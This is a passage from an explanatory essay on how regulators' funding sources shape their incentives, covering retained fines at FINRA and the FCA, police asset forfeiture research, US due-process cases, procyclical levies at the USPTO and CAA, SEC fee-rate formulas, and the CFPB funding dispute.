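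Still, the saving is small for an organisation of FINRA's size, and no individual employee receives it. FINRA keeps the fines, yet its case count has fallen for years, so the incentive cannot be very strong.

### The FCA: other firms pay lower fees

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, used the fines it collected from banks to reduce the annual levy on other financial firms. In June 2012 it fined Barclays £59.5 million for trying to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Channel 4's *Where will Barclays fines go* (2012) reported that the Chancellor, George Osborne, told the Commons he was considering a change so that such fines would benefit taxpayers.

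The government announced the change that October in a press release, *Bank fines to be used to support Britain's Armed Forces community*. It backdated the new rule to April 2012 to cover the Barclays fine, and promised £35 million to the armed forces community. In February 2013 the FSA fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £87.5 million. The state had rescued the bank and owned most of it, so taxpayers would bear most of the fine, and under the old rule other firms would have benefited. The government said in a debate that everything left after enforcement costs would now go back to the taxpayer (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

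A reasonable defence of the old rule was that honest firms should not have to pay for policing dishonest ones. The FSA persuaded the Treasury to let it deduct its enforcement costs from fines before handing over the rest, according to a letter published as the FCA's *Freedom of Information*. Parliament wrote this compromise into the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which now governs the FCA.

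Each year the FCA adds up the penalties it has received and subtracts what it spent on enforcement in particular cases and on collecting penalties. It pays the remainder to the Treasury, which can issue directions on what counts as an enforcement cost. The FCA has to use the part it retains for the benefit of regulated firms, which it does by reducing their fees the following year. If it received *P* in penalties and spent *E* on enforcement, the amount it retains is

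R = min(P, E)

and it collects its budget minus *R* from firms. The table uses the 2026/27 budget of £788.9 million and assumes enforcement costs of £72.4 million, which is the amount the FCA retained from the previous year.

| Penalties received | Used to reduce fees | Paid to the Treasury | Fees collected from firms | FCA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | £788.9m | £788.9m |
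| £40m | £40m | None | £748.9m | £788.9m |
| £129m | £72.4m | £56.6m | £716.5m | £788.9m |
| £1,471m | £72.4m | £1,398.6m | £716.5m | £788.9m |

The third row is close to the FCA's position in 2025/26, when it imposed fines of over £129 million, according to its *Enforcement data*. The last row uses the FCA's 2014 fines. The FCA's budget is the same in every row, so it gains no income by fining a firm. The act also forbids it to consider its own expenses when setting its policy on the size of penalties.

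According to the FCA's *Financial Penalty Scheme*, rebates go to the fee blocks that pay for enforcement, in proportion to each block's share of the budgeted enforcement cost. In 2026/27 portfolio managers get 28.8% off their variable fees, banks 11.7% and investment advisers 6%, while consumer credit firms get nothing. A firm fined in one year gets no rebate the next. For an investment manager with £100 billion under management, the lost rebate would be about £130,000, which is trivial compared with most fines on firms of that size.

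In its letter, the FCA wrote that the industry does not bear the cost of enforcement because of the deduction. This is true only when penalties cover that cost. Rebates doubled from £35.1 million in 2024/25 to £71.2 million in 2025/26, according to the FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*. Enforcement costs are unlikely to have doubled in a year, so penalties most likely fell short in 2024/25 and firms paid the difference.

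The FCA does have a weaker interest in fines, because they make its budget easier to defend. Without the £72.4 million, firms' fees for 2026/27 would have been 10% higher, and trade bodies would have complained more. The scheme also makes extra enforcement cheap for firms. Once penalties exceed enforcement costs, each additional pound the FCA spends on a case comes out of the Treasury's share and is taken off firms' fees the next year. Firms therefore have little financial reason to oppose a larger enforcement budget in a year of heavy fines.

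### The Treasury, scholarships and victims

Most of the fine money now goes to the Treasury in years with large cases. In the first year of the new rule, the FSA received £381.8 million in penalties and kept £40.6 million, according to COVER's *Financial penalties retained by FCA used to cut fees*. By 10 December 2014, the FCA had paid the Treasury £1.37 billion from that year's fines.

This moves the financial interest in fines from the regulator to the government. The New Statesman (2013) hoped that the change would not encourage the government to fine firms just to improve its finances. That risk seems modest, because ministers don't decide the FCA's cases and these sums are small for a national government. The risk would be greater if ministers came to rely on fines to fund particular causes, because the beneficiaries would then have a reason to press for more fines. The £35 million for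 the armed forces community was a step in that direction.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reserves the PCAOB's penalties for merit scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB cannot spend them on its own operations. Some of the money may still help the profession, since many of the students will go on to work for audit firms.

The same act allows the SEC to put penalties into a "Fair Fund" and distribute them to investors harmed by the misconduct. The money then goes to the people with the strongest claim to it, but only if the regulator can identify them and calculate their losses. The victims of weak money-laundering controls, for example, are hard to identify.

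Regulators can fine a firm and also order it to compensate its customers. The FCA secured £82.1 million in payments to consumers and investors in 2025/26. A regulator that keeps its fines has a financial reason to prefer them to compensation, particularly when a firm cannot afford both. FINRA says it gives priority to restitution where possible. In 2025 its fines were about five times as large as the restitution it obtained, but this does not show a bias, because many of its cases concern failures that caused no measurable loss to customers.

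### What keeping fines does to enforcement

The main argument for letting a regulator keep its fines is that enforcement costs money. A large investigation can occupy lawyers and accountants for years, and the firm under investigation can usually outspend the regulator. If the regulator's budget is fixed and all the fines go elsewhere, each large case takes staff away from other work. If it keeps the fines, successful cases can pay for later ones, and wrongdoers cover the cost instead of honest firms or taxpayers.

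But the regulator then has a reason to choose cases by how much money they will bring in. The FCA says that at least half of its enforcement operations involve possible crimes. It secured 17 criminal convictions in 2025/26, up from 5 the year before, while its final notices, which set out its formal decisions, fell from 37 to 30. Criminal courts set the fines after a conviction, so prosecutions do not add to the FCA's penalty receipts. If the FCA depended on those receipts, it would lose income whenever it assigned a prosecutor to a fraud trial, and a civil case against a rich bank would look more attractive than one against a fraudster who had already spent the money.

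A regulator that needs cash would also tend to settle early. It would rather have $20 million this year than a fine that might bring in $30 million after four years of appeals. Early settlements can be good for the public, since they bring faster results and free staff for other cases. But a regulator that cares mainly about the payment may give up other terms, such as an admission of wrongdoing, the removal of a manager or a change in how the business works.

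Fines are also an unstable source of income. The FCA's fines in 2014 were more than three times the £452 million it had budgeted for regular work in 2014/15. By 2025/26 they had fallen by more than 90%. A regulator that had hired staff because of the 2014 figures would have had to dismiss them or find new offenders to fine. A regulator that relied on fines would also lose income whenever it deterred misconduct.

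The FCA's system removes these distortions, but it doesn't give the FCA extra money for a large case. The FCA deducts its enforcement costs from the fines and returns that money to firms as lower fees, so it has to pay for the case from a budget fixed in advance. There is little sign so far that this has left enforcement short of resources. The division that handles enforcement had an average of 774 staff in 2025/26, up from 735 a year earlier. But the FCA sets its own budget, so it can protect enforcement in a way that a regulator dependent on a legislature for its budget might not be able to.

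### Evidence from American police forces

Direct evidence on how retained fines affect financial regulators is scarce, but economists have studied American police forces, which face a similar incentive. Under civil asset forfeiture, police can seize money or property they suspect is connected to a crime, often without a conviction. State laws differ in how much of the proceeds the police can keep.

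In *Finders Keepers* (2007), Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson combined records of police seizures with data on county budgets. They found that local governments cut their own funding for the police when seizures rose, especially when public finances were tight. Police responded to what they gained after these cuts, not just to the share the law let them keep.

*To Serve and Collect* (Michael Makowsky, Thomas Stratmann and Alex Tabarrok, 2019) tests whether police make arrests to raise revenue. If they do, arrests that lead to seizures should increase when a local government runs a deficit, and increase more in states whose forfeiture rules let officials easily keep the proceeds. The paper finds this pattern in arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drug offences, drunk driving and prostitution. Among white people, it finds the pattern in arrests for prostitution but not for drugs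 or drunk driving.

The effect depended on who kept the money, which a recession would not readily explain, even though it could increase both crime and deficits. The racial pattern also suggests that police sought revenue from people they expected to be less able to resist, although arrest data cannot show what officers were thinking.

The incentive is probably weaker for regulators of large firms than for police forces. An officer can seize cash at the roadside, and a lawyer may cost the owner more than the amount seized. A regulator has to build a case against a company that has its own lawyers, can appeal, and may have friends in the legislature. Regulators also deal with the same firms for years and need their cooperation. The evidence from police forces probably applies best to small firms that cannot afford to contest a fine, the group Mark Cuban's brief described.

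Baicker and Jacobson's finding about budgets should apply more widely. A legislature or board that knows fines are coming in can cut the regulator's other funding, leaving it with no more money than before. FINRA's board could do this by lowering fees or paying larger rebates after a year of heavy fines. The FCA's scheme does so openly and almost completely, since firms' fees fall by exactly the amount of the penalties the FCA retains.

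### The constitutional limit in the United States

The US Constitution limits how far decision makers can profit from penalties. *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned a village mayor near Cincinnati who tried a man for possessing alcohol during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for the case, which he would not have received for an acquittal, and he earned about $100 a month from such cases. The village also kept part of the fines. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the arrangement would tempt an average person acting as judge to forget how much proof a conviction requires.

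The Court extended this principle in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972). The mayor's pay did not depend on convictions, but fines and fees from his court had provided more than a third of the village's revenue in each of several years. He was responsible for the village's finances, and the Court held that this made him too partial to act as judge.

In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Supreme Court held officials who bring cases to a looser standard of impartiality than judges. The Department of Labor had assessed $103,000 in penalties against Jerrico, a company that managed fast-food restaurants, for employing children illegally. An administrative law judge reduced this to $18,500. The penalties reimbursed the enforcement office for its costs, and Jerrico argued that this biased the office. The Court rejected the argument without dissent, reasoning that the official who assessed the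 penalty acted more like a prosecutor than a judge, and that the company could get a fresh hearing before an independent judge. No official's salary depended on the penalties, which amounted to less than 1% of the office's budget, and the office had returned more unspent money to the Treasury than it had collected in penalties.

The Court accepted that a financial interest could distort prosecutors' decisions too, but left open how large an interest would be unconstitutional. The three cases suggest that the limit depends on who decides the case, whether that person also manages the budget, and how much of the budget comes from penalties.

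FINRA's fines are 4.6% of its operating revenue, which is between the figures in *Jerrico* and *Monroeville* but much closer to *Jerrico*. The due process limit may not apply to FINRA if courts continue to treat it as a private body, as Judge Howell did in Alpine's case. FINRA's rule that pay does not depend on fines addresses the problem in *Tumey*, where the judge was paid from the fines he imposed, but the panels that hear its cases still belong to the organisation that receives the money. An appeal to the SEC, which does not receive FINRA's fines, reduces the risk of bias.

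These cases set only a minimum standard of fairness for the accused. They protect against excessive severity, so they would not help the public if a regulator were too lenient because it depended on a levy.

### Can fines offset the leniency of a levy?

A regulator with a fixed-rate levy might be too lenient, and one that keeps its fines might be too severe. Combining the two would not necessarily cancel out the biases. The hypothetical regulator introduced at the start charges 0.2% of sales, and its largest firm has sales of $5 billion. The table shows how three decisions about that firm would change the regulator's income in the first year, assuming that no rival takes over the lost sales.

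| Decision | Fixed-rate levy, regulator keeps fines | Fixed-rate levy, fines go to the treasury | Fixed-total levy, fines go to the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine the firm $10 million | +$10 million | No change | No change |
| Order a safety measure that cuts its sales by 20% | −$2 million | −$2 million | No change |
| Close the firm | −$10 million | −$10 million | No change |

In the first column, the regulator gains most by fining the firm and letting it stay open. The fine does not make up for the loss from a safety order, because the regulator can fine the firm without issuing one. A dangerous firm that stays open can also pay the levy and further fines in later years. Combining the two sources of income would therefore bias the regulator towards punishing harm when the public may have needed the regulator to prevent it.

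The two incentives also differ greatly in size. At a levy rate of 0.2%, a $1 fine brings in as much as the levy on $500 of sales. FINRA's $26 million fine on Robinhood brought it about as much as a year of charges on $12.5 billion of its members' revenues. In an ordinary disciplinary case, a fine the regulator keeps would exceed any levy income it might lose, unless the case drove a large firm out of business for years. To balance the two incentives, a legislature would have to set the share of fines the regulator keeps for each kind of case, which would require knowing in advance how much each decision would shrink the firm.

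Fines give a regulator little reason to write a new rule that would shrink the whole industry. The rule would reduce its levy income, and although breaches might later bring in some fines, a rule that firms obeyed would bring in none. The regulator would gain most from rules that firms often break and that hardly reduce their sales.

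## What happens to fee-funded regulators in a downturn

Levies are a steadier source of income than fines, but a fixed-rate levy still raises the most in a boom and the least in a slump. A regulator that spends what it receives each year therefore has a procyclical budget. Its workload tends to move in the opposite direction, because firms fail and disciplinary cases multiply once a slump begins, as FINRA's did after 2008. Those cases can take years to build.

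Berenberg-Gossler and Pina, in *Financial Regulatory Actions over the Cycle*, counted 9,750 regulatory actions against American investment advisers between 1990 and 2019. There were fewer actions after booms and more after busts, with a delay. The data can't show whether advisers had misbehaved more or regulators had become stricter. The extra cases came when a regulator with a fixed-rate levy would probably have been short of money.

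### Five years of income and work

The table shows the finances of the hypothetical regulator with the 0.2% levy over five years of boom and slump. Its income and the cost of its necessary work both total $100 million, so the rate is high enough on average.

| Year | Industry sales | Levy income | Cost of necessary work | Work left undone without a reserve | Reserve at year end, if it keeps one |
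|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, steady growth | $10.0 billion | $20 million | $18 million | none | $2 million |
| 2, boom | $12.5 billion | $25 million | $17 million | none | $10 million |
| 3, slump begins | $9.0 billion | $18 million | $20 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| 4, slump | $8.0 billion | $16 million | $24 million | $8 million | none |
| 5, recovery | $10.5 billion | $21 million | $21 million | none | none |

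Without a reserve, the regulator can't afford a third of its work in year 4. It had $10 million more than it needed in the first two years, but it may have spent that on staff it then has to dismiss as the cases arrive. A reserve would let it do all the work. FINRA used its savings this way to cover its losses in 2022 and 2023. But the reserve in the table is large enough only because the boom came first. If the slump had come in year 1, the reserve would have been empty.

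Some levies, including FINRA's main assessment, are based on the previous year's revenue, which delays the shortage but doesn't prevent it. The hypothetical regulator would collect $25 million in year 3, when the slump begins, but only $18 million in year 4 and $16 million in year 5. It would leave $11 million of work undone over those two years.

### The US Patent and Trademark Office in 2009

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants patents and registers trademarks. It has relied entirely on user fees since 1991, although Congress decides each year how much of the money it may spend. The USPTO doesn't supervise an industry, but the law fixes its main fees, so its income rises and falls with demand, much as a regulator's would under a fixed-rate levy.

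For the fiscal year that ended in September 2009, Congress let the USPTO spend up to $2,010.1 million in fees. The office collected $1,874.2 million, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2009* (2009). That was $136 million below the limit but only 0.3% less than the year before. Almost flat income caused a financial crisis because the office had planned for growth. It had increased its number of patent examiners by 11% to 15% in each of the previous four years.

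Patent applications fell by 2.3% and trademark applications by 12.3%. Companies also saved money by letting old patents lapse. Owners must pay maintenance fees at intervals to keep a patent in force, and these fees are the patent office's largest source of income. The share who paid the second of the three fees, due about seven years after the grant, fell from 73.7% to 63.5%. The office couldn't respond by raising its fees, because they followed consumer prices, which were hardly rising. CBS News reported that having no increase scheduled for the next year would cost the office another $30 million, because applicants had no reason to hurry to file at the old rates.

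The US patent office cut its spending by almost $200 million. It stopped all overtime, suspended hiring of examiners except for offers made by February 2009, and postponed work on its computer systems. The number of examiners still grew by 2.4% over the fiscal year, to 6,243. But by December the office had fewer examiners than in January, according to Drummond (2009), in *US Senate Votes to Leave Patent Office Underfunded for 2010*.

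The backlog of patent applications shrank slightly, because fewer new ones arrived and examiners issued 10% more first decisions. The office's director, David Kappos, wrote that it could have shrunk much more if the office had had money for hiring and overtime. The average wait for a final outcome rose from 32.2 to 34.6 months. Kappos's predecessor, John Doll, estimated that the office would need almost two years to clear the backlog even if it accepted no new applications, according to Drug Discovery News' *Patent office budget shortfall will have long term effects*.

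Some of the savings also reduced the office's later income, because examiners on overtime had been doing work that earned fees. Granting a patent late also delays its maintenance fees, the last of which is due more than a decade after the grant, and a patent that is never granted brings in no maintenance fees.

The office had collected more than enough money in better years to cover its 2009 gap, but it couldn't draw on the surplus because Congress had not let it spend all its earlier fees. The unspent fees had accumulated to $528.7 million, almost four times the gap.

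In July 2009 Congress passed a law that let the USPTO cover a shortfall in patent fees with surplus trademark fees until June 2010, provided it repaid them by September 2014. The office cut spending enough to finish the fiscal year without borrowing. It also asked for the power to set its own fees. For fiscal 2010 it requested only the $1,930 million it expected to collect, and acknowledged that this was less than it needed for a desirable level of output.

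Demand then recovered, and the spending limit became the problem. In December 2009 the Senate had passed a bill that kept the office's funding at about the 2009 level, and Drummond complained that it sent any excess fees to the Treasury. Maintenance fees rose by $126.4 million, or 23.1%, in fiscal 2010. According to the USPTO's *Statement of Budgetary Resources*, Congress had to pass a supplementary law before the office could spend another $129.0 million of its fees, partly on examiners and overtime.

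The slump was probably easier for the patent office than it would have been for a bank supervisor, because the office's new work fell along with its income, while a supervisor's work would have increased.

### The UK Civil Aviation Authority in the pandemic

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates airlines, airports and holiday companies, and charges them for doing so. UK airports handled 73.8 million passengers in 2020, the fewest since 1985, according to International Airport Review's *New data shows the severe impact of COVID-19*. Most of those passengers travelled before April, and summer traffic was the lowest since 1975.

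Air passenger numbers fell in 2020 to their 1985 level, and the income of a regulator that charged a set amount per passenger would have fallen with them. Its work would not have shrunk as much, because an airline has to meet the same safety standards when its planes are nearly empty. Parked aircraft and pilots who are out of practice may also need extra checks before they return to service.

Dividing a fixed total among the airlines would not have solved the problem, since they had very little revenue. A year after the Chancellor promised a support package for aviation, the industry had still not received one. When a whole industry stops, a regulator can use its reserves, ask taxpayers for money or borrow against future charges. If it borrows, the industry still pays in the end, through higher bills during the recovery.

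The CAA's experience with the Air Travel Trust shows a related weakness. The trust refunds holidaymakers when a travel company fails and is funded by a charge on bookings, so its income falls when failures are most likely. The trust published its accounts for the first year of the pandemic almost 18 months late, and the CAA blamed "resourcing challenges", according to Travel Weekly's *CAA blames pandemic ‘resource challenges’ for delay to Air Travel Trust accounts*. The magazine understood that uncertainty about future bookings also contributed, because the trustees had to judge whether the trust had enough money to continue. The delay is only weak evidence that lost income reduced the CAA's capacity, since the pandemic disrupted most organisations however they were funded.

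### When the total is fixed

A fixed-total levy protects the regulator's income in a slump, but it raises the rate firms pay when they can least afford it. If the hypothetical regulator charged exactly what its necessary work cost each year, in the boom it would need $17 million from sales of $12.5 billion, a rate of 0.14%. In year 4 it would need $24 million from sales of $8 billion, a rate of 0.30%.

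The bill for a firm with steady sales of $1 billion would rise from $1.4 million to $3 million. If its profit margin fell from 10% to 2% over the same period, the levy would grow from 1.4% of its profit to 15%. The same thing happened, less severely, to the claims companies that the FCA regulates when their turnover fell and their rate rose. Firms that fail stop paying, which raises the rate for the rest, as reactor closures do at the NRC.

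The pressure on the regulator to cut its budget is therefore strongest when its workload is heaviest. The rise in the levy is small compared with the fall in industry sales ($7 million against $4.5 billion in the example). But the levy is one of the few costs that firms can hope to reduce by lobbying, and a request for lower fees sounds reasonable when they are laying off staff. The effect of this pressure depends on who sets the regulator's budget. The FCA sets its own and can keep it despite complaints, while the NRC has to persuade Congress to approve its budget.

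### Why support for regulation rises after a crash

The law professor John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls the rise and fall of political support for regulation the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Drawing on Olson's point about small groups, he argues that the financial industry usually gets its way because investors are too numerous and scattered to organise easily. After a crash, the public is angry enough for ambitious politicians to organise it and pass a law. When the anger fades, regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back.

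Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the pattern to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when share prices collapsed and the British Parliament then restricted the formation of companies. The American laws that followed the crash of 1929 lasted about fifty years with little change, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 began to erode within a few years. The act required regulators to write rules restricting bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and circulated a new version in 2016, but had adopted neither by 2018.

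In 2018 Congress also raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee accepts that the old threshold was probably too low, but points out that Countrywide would have fallen between the old and new ones. He saw no similar retreat in Europe, possibly because no single election there can change the European Commission's direction.

McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, adds a psychological cause: the availability bias, the habit of giving too much weight to recent and vivid events. In a boom, the public, the industry and the regulators all forget the last crash. McDonnell argues that financial rules should tighten in booms to restrain borrowing and loosen after a crash so that banks can lend, but that this bias usually leads governments to do the reverse.

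Scholars disagree about which half of the cycle does more harm. Coffee worries most about the loosening of regulation in booms. Roberta Romano argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that laws passed in a crisis are often badly designed and hard to repeal, so costly rules accumulate with each crisis. McDonnell takes a middle position based on his reading of American history. He thinks regulation is badly timed but its long-run level is about right.

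Coffee's and McDonnell's accounts contradict Peltzman, who expected regulation to favour producers in depressions. The evidence on investment advisers is mixed. To isolate the effect of growth, Berenberg-Gossler and Pina used changes in national military spending, which stimulate some states' economies more than others. State regulators took fewer actions for up to five years after such a stimulus, as Coffee and McDonnell would predict, but federal regulators took more.

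### Do levies dampen the cycle or worsen it?

In a boom, a levy can keep a regulator funded after legislators have lost interest. By contrast, the SEC needs Congress's approval for its budget, which fell by 10% between 2004 and 2007 while the industry it supervised grew by 50%, according to the CBS News opinion piece *How Congress Is Setting Up The SEC to Fail*. The piece doesn't explain how it measured the industry. Seligman (2004), in *Self-Funding for the Securities and Exchange Commission*, made a similar complaint about the years before the 2002 accounting scandals. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that the budgets of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission grew much more slowly than those of bank supervisors that don't depend on appropriations.

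In June 2010, House and Senate negotiators reportedly agreed to let the SEC fund itself from its fees, but they dropped the idea less than two weeks later, according to Compliance Week. Congress still set the SEC's budget in 2015, when a House committee approved a bill to freeze it at $222 million less than the agency had requested.

McDonnell concludes that reducing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's budget independence would make the cycle worse. But lenders don't pay for the bureau, so this supports freeing regulators from annual budget votes, but not specifically charging the industry.

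Money also does little if the regulator doesn't want to use it. The OTS's income grew during the mortgage boom, yet the agency did not make Washington Mutual correct its faults. State regulators of investment advisers brought fewer cases when their state's economy was growing, although growth should have left them with more money, whether from taxes or fees. A fixed-rate levy may even weaken a regulator's will to act, because it makes the regulator's income depend on the boom.

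Appropriations have an advantage after a crash because a legislature can vote more money however far the industry's revenue has fallen. Congress increased the budgets of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission after 2008. The Federal Bar Association, a lawyers' group, argued that agencies which set their own budgets can respond faster in a crisis because they don't have to wait for the annual vote. That is true of an agency that has savings or can raise its rates, but the patent office had no usable savings and could not raise its main fees.

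A fixed-rate levy without a reserve therefore leaves a regulator short of money after a crash, when it has political support, and well funded in a boom, when there is little support for using the money. Coffee thought the retreat from Dodd-Frank would begin within a few years at most. If a regulator has to wait for its industry to recover before it can hire investigators, the public may already have lost interest.

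## Ways to separate a regulator's budget from the size of its industry

Legislatures and regulators can loosen the link between a regulator's income and the size of its industry in several ways. Each removes some biases but leaves others, and the legislature or regulator that adopts one can usually drop it later.

### A total set by an outside body

Congress decides how much the NRC and the SEC may spend, and the SEC does the same for the PCAOB, so these regulators' budgets don't automatically grow with their industries. But the stake in industry growth can then pass to whoever sets the budget, as it did to Congress in the SEC's case.

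The SEC collects fees on share sales, new issues of securities and takeovers. Exchanges and FINRA pay the fee on share sales, which depends on the dollar value of the sales. Congress used to fix the rates by law, at about $33 per million dollars for share sales and $200 per million for new issues. In fiscal 2000, near the peak of a stock market boom, the fees brought in $2.27 billion, six times the SEC's budget of $368 million, according to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002). Jickling's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity* (2002) showed that share sales and new issues each supplied about half of the fee revenue.

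The SEC could not spend the difference. In 2001 the surplus was almost $1.7 billion, and the congressional subcommittees that voted on the SEC's budget could use it to offset spending on other agencies. Heavy trading therefore benefited the subcommittees rather than the SEC. The Clinton administration opposed cutting the fees because it had higher budget priorities.

The SEC's workload grew faster than its staff. Over about a decade, its workload grew by 60% to 264%, depending on the area, and its staffing by 9% to 166%. The White House budget office cut the SEC's request in seven of the ten years to 2001, and the House of Representatives voted for less than the president had requested in every one of them, although the Senate usually restored most of the money. After Enron collapsed, the SEC asked for 100 more staff, but by July 2002 unrelated disputes had kept Congress from passing the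 bill that contained the money. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then authorised $776 million for fiscal 2003, but at the end of 2002 the SEC was still operating on the previous year's $438 million because Congress had adjourned without appropriating the new money.

If an outside body sets a regulator's total budget, the regulator depends on that body's politics. The safeguard is also weaker if that body approves whatever the regulator requests, as critics said the SEC did for the PCAOB before 2026.

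### A rate recalculated each year

Congress first tried to reduce the SEC's surplus by lowering the fixed rates. A 1996 law was supposed to bring collections down to roughly the SEC's running costs within ten years, but share prices and trading then rose so fast that collections kept growing.

The Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act of January 2002 lowered the rates again and set dollar targets for each year to 2011. The SEC had to adjust the rates so that collections were "reasonably likely" to meet the targets. But Congress set the targets far above the SEC's budget. The 2003 targets totalled $1.33 billion, while the president requested $467 million for the agency. According to the SEC's *Fee Rates Rule*, the act also required one last adjustment to set the transaction rate from 2012 onwards. This would have brought back a fixed-rate levy.

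In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act tied the fee to the appropriation instead. The SEC must now choose a rate that is likely to raise exactly what Congress has voted for the year:

t = (A − C) / V

Here *A* is the appropriation, *C* is what the SEC expects to collect before the new rate starts, and *V* is the expected value of sales in the rest of the year. A new rate can't start until 60 days after Congress passes the appropriation, and the old rate applies until then.

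Late budgets make the SEC's transaction fee rate jump. In fiscal 2024 a rate of $8 per million stayed in force for eight months, and the SEC then had to raise it to catch up, according to the SEC (2024). The catch-up rate of $27.80 continued into fiscal 2025, when trading was growing quickly and Congress did not pass the full-year budget until March. By 13 May 2025 the SEC expected to have collected $3.52 billion, 61% more than its appropriation of $2.19 billion, according to its *Order Making Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2025). The formula produced a rate of minus $23.40, but the law makes no provision for paying traders, so the SEC set the rate at zero.

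Congress was late again the following year and passed the SEC's budget on 3 February 2026, so the zero rate lasted until 3 April. The SEC then had to raise the whole year's $2,149 million from the $104.1 trillion of sales it expected between 4 April and the end of August. SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) divides that amount by those sales to get the current rate of $20.60 per million dollars, or about 21 cents on a sale of $10,000. If the SEC had collected the money over the full year's sales, the rate would have been about $8.40. It stays at $20.60 until 60 days after Congress passes the fiscal 2027 appropriation (SEC, 2026).

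| Period | Transaction fee per $1 million of sales | Reason for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2000 | about $33 | Fixed by law |
| From December 2001 | $15.00 | Fee Relief Act |
| From April 2002 | $30.10 | Trading fell far below the forecast |
| Fiscal 2023 and the first eight months of fiscal 2024 | $8.00 | Matched to the appropriation |
| Until 13 May 2025 | $27.80 | Catching up after a late budget |
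| 14 May 2025 to 3 April 2026 | $0.00 | Target already exceeded |
| From 4 April 2026 | $20.60 | A full year's budget raised in five months |

The yearly calculation removes the SEC's stake in trading, because heavier trading lowers the rate. But it leaves payers with a larger bill when markets fall. In April 2002 the rate doubled because of what the SEC's *Fee Rate Advisory #9 for Fiscal Year 2002* (2002) called a "dramatic decline" in the value of trades. Congress could undo the safeguard by fixing the rate again or, as it did in 2002, by setting the target above the SEC's costs.

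### Limits tied to inflation

An inflation limit stops a regulator's budget from growing with its industry, even if the regulator sets the budget itself. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, has such a limit. It is part of the Bank of England, whose governing body, the Court, has barred the Bank's operating budget and core levies from rising faster than consumer prices in 2026/27.

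The Bank of England says its core levies are rising by 3%, from £695 million to £715 million. They consist of the PRA's levy, a smaller levy for supervising payment and clearing systems, and the part of another levy that pays for the Bank's policy work. The PRA's levy is falling by 1% to £345 million, while the policy part is rising by 8%. The limit applies to the total, so in another year the PRA's levy could outpace inflation if the others grew more slowly.

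The limit doesn't cover everything the industry pays. Total levies and fees rose by 9%, to £1,289 million, mostly because the Bank is recovering interest it pays financial firms on their reserves. That charge depends on interest rates and is unrelated to the cost of supervision, so there is a good reason to exclude it. But any limit with exclusions gives a regulator an incentive to reclassify costs. The Court also set this limit itself and can lift it.

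A legislature can limit by law how much a regulator collects in fees. The SEC's fee on new issues of securities has a yearly revenue target that rises with inflation, from $887.8 million in fiscal 2026 to $919.1 million in fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq (2026). The fee rate fell from $138.10 to $87.00 per million dollars of securities over the same period, which implies that the SEC expected the value of new issues to grow by more than 60%. The target limits what companies pay but doesn't limit the SEC's spending, because Congress sets the agency's budget separately.

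### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates loans, credit cards and other financial products, is funded by the Federal Reserve rather than by lenders. The bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap that rises with inflation. The bureau's budget therefore doesn't change when lending grows or a lender closes. Congress doesn't vote on the budget each year, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024.

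The next challenge came from the executive branch in November 2025, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was paying more interest than it earned, so on this reading the bureau had nothing to request. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, adopted the opinion and declined to ask for more money. According to *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* (Hill, 2026), the policy almost shut down the bureau.

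Three federal judges rejected this reading, in December 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. The third, Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia. She held that earnings meant revenue before expenses and that the director had a duty to request the money the bureau needed, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026). She noted that the government's reading would make the bureau's funding depend on interest rates and the Federal Reserve's balance sheet. She was also the first of the three to find a constitutional violation, because the refusal to request money interfered with Congress's power over spending, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). By then Vought had requested money under court order and under protest.

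Congress can also change the formula. In June 2026 all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's funding in full and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In September a House committee voted 28 to 21 for a bill that would instead make the bureau depend on annual appropriations (National Law Review, 2026, *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations*). Vought had urged lawmakers to rein in the bureau's funding and said it shouldn't "exist in its current form" (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*).

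The bureau's staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to GAO figures quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026). It began one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026), compared with a historical average of about 29 a year. The funding dispute can't explain most of this decline, because the bureau was already dropping major cases in February 2025, nine months before the legal opinion. In its report, the bureau attributes the change to new priorities.

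The funding law protected the bureau from lenders and from the annual budget vote, but it relied on the director to request the money. A law requiring the Federal Reserve to transfer a set sum every year without a request would fix this, though it would not make the director spend the money on enforcement.

### Budgets for several years

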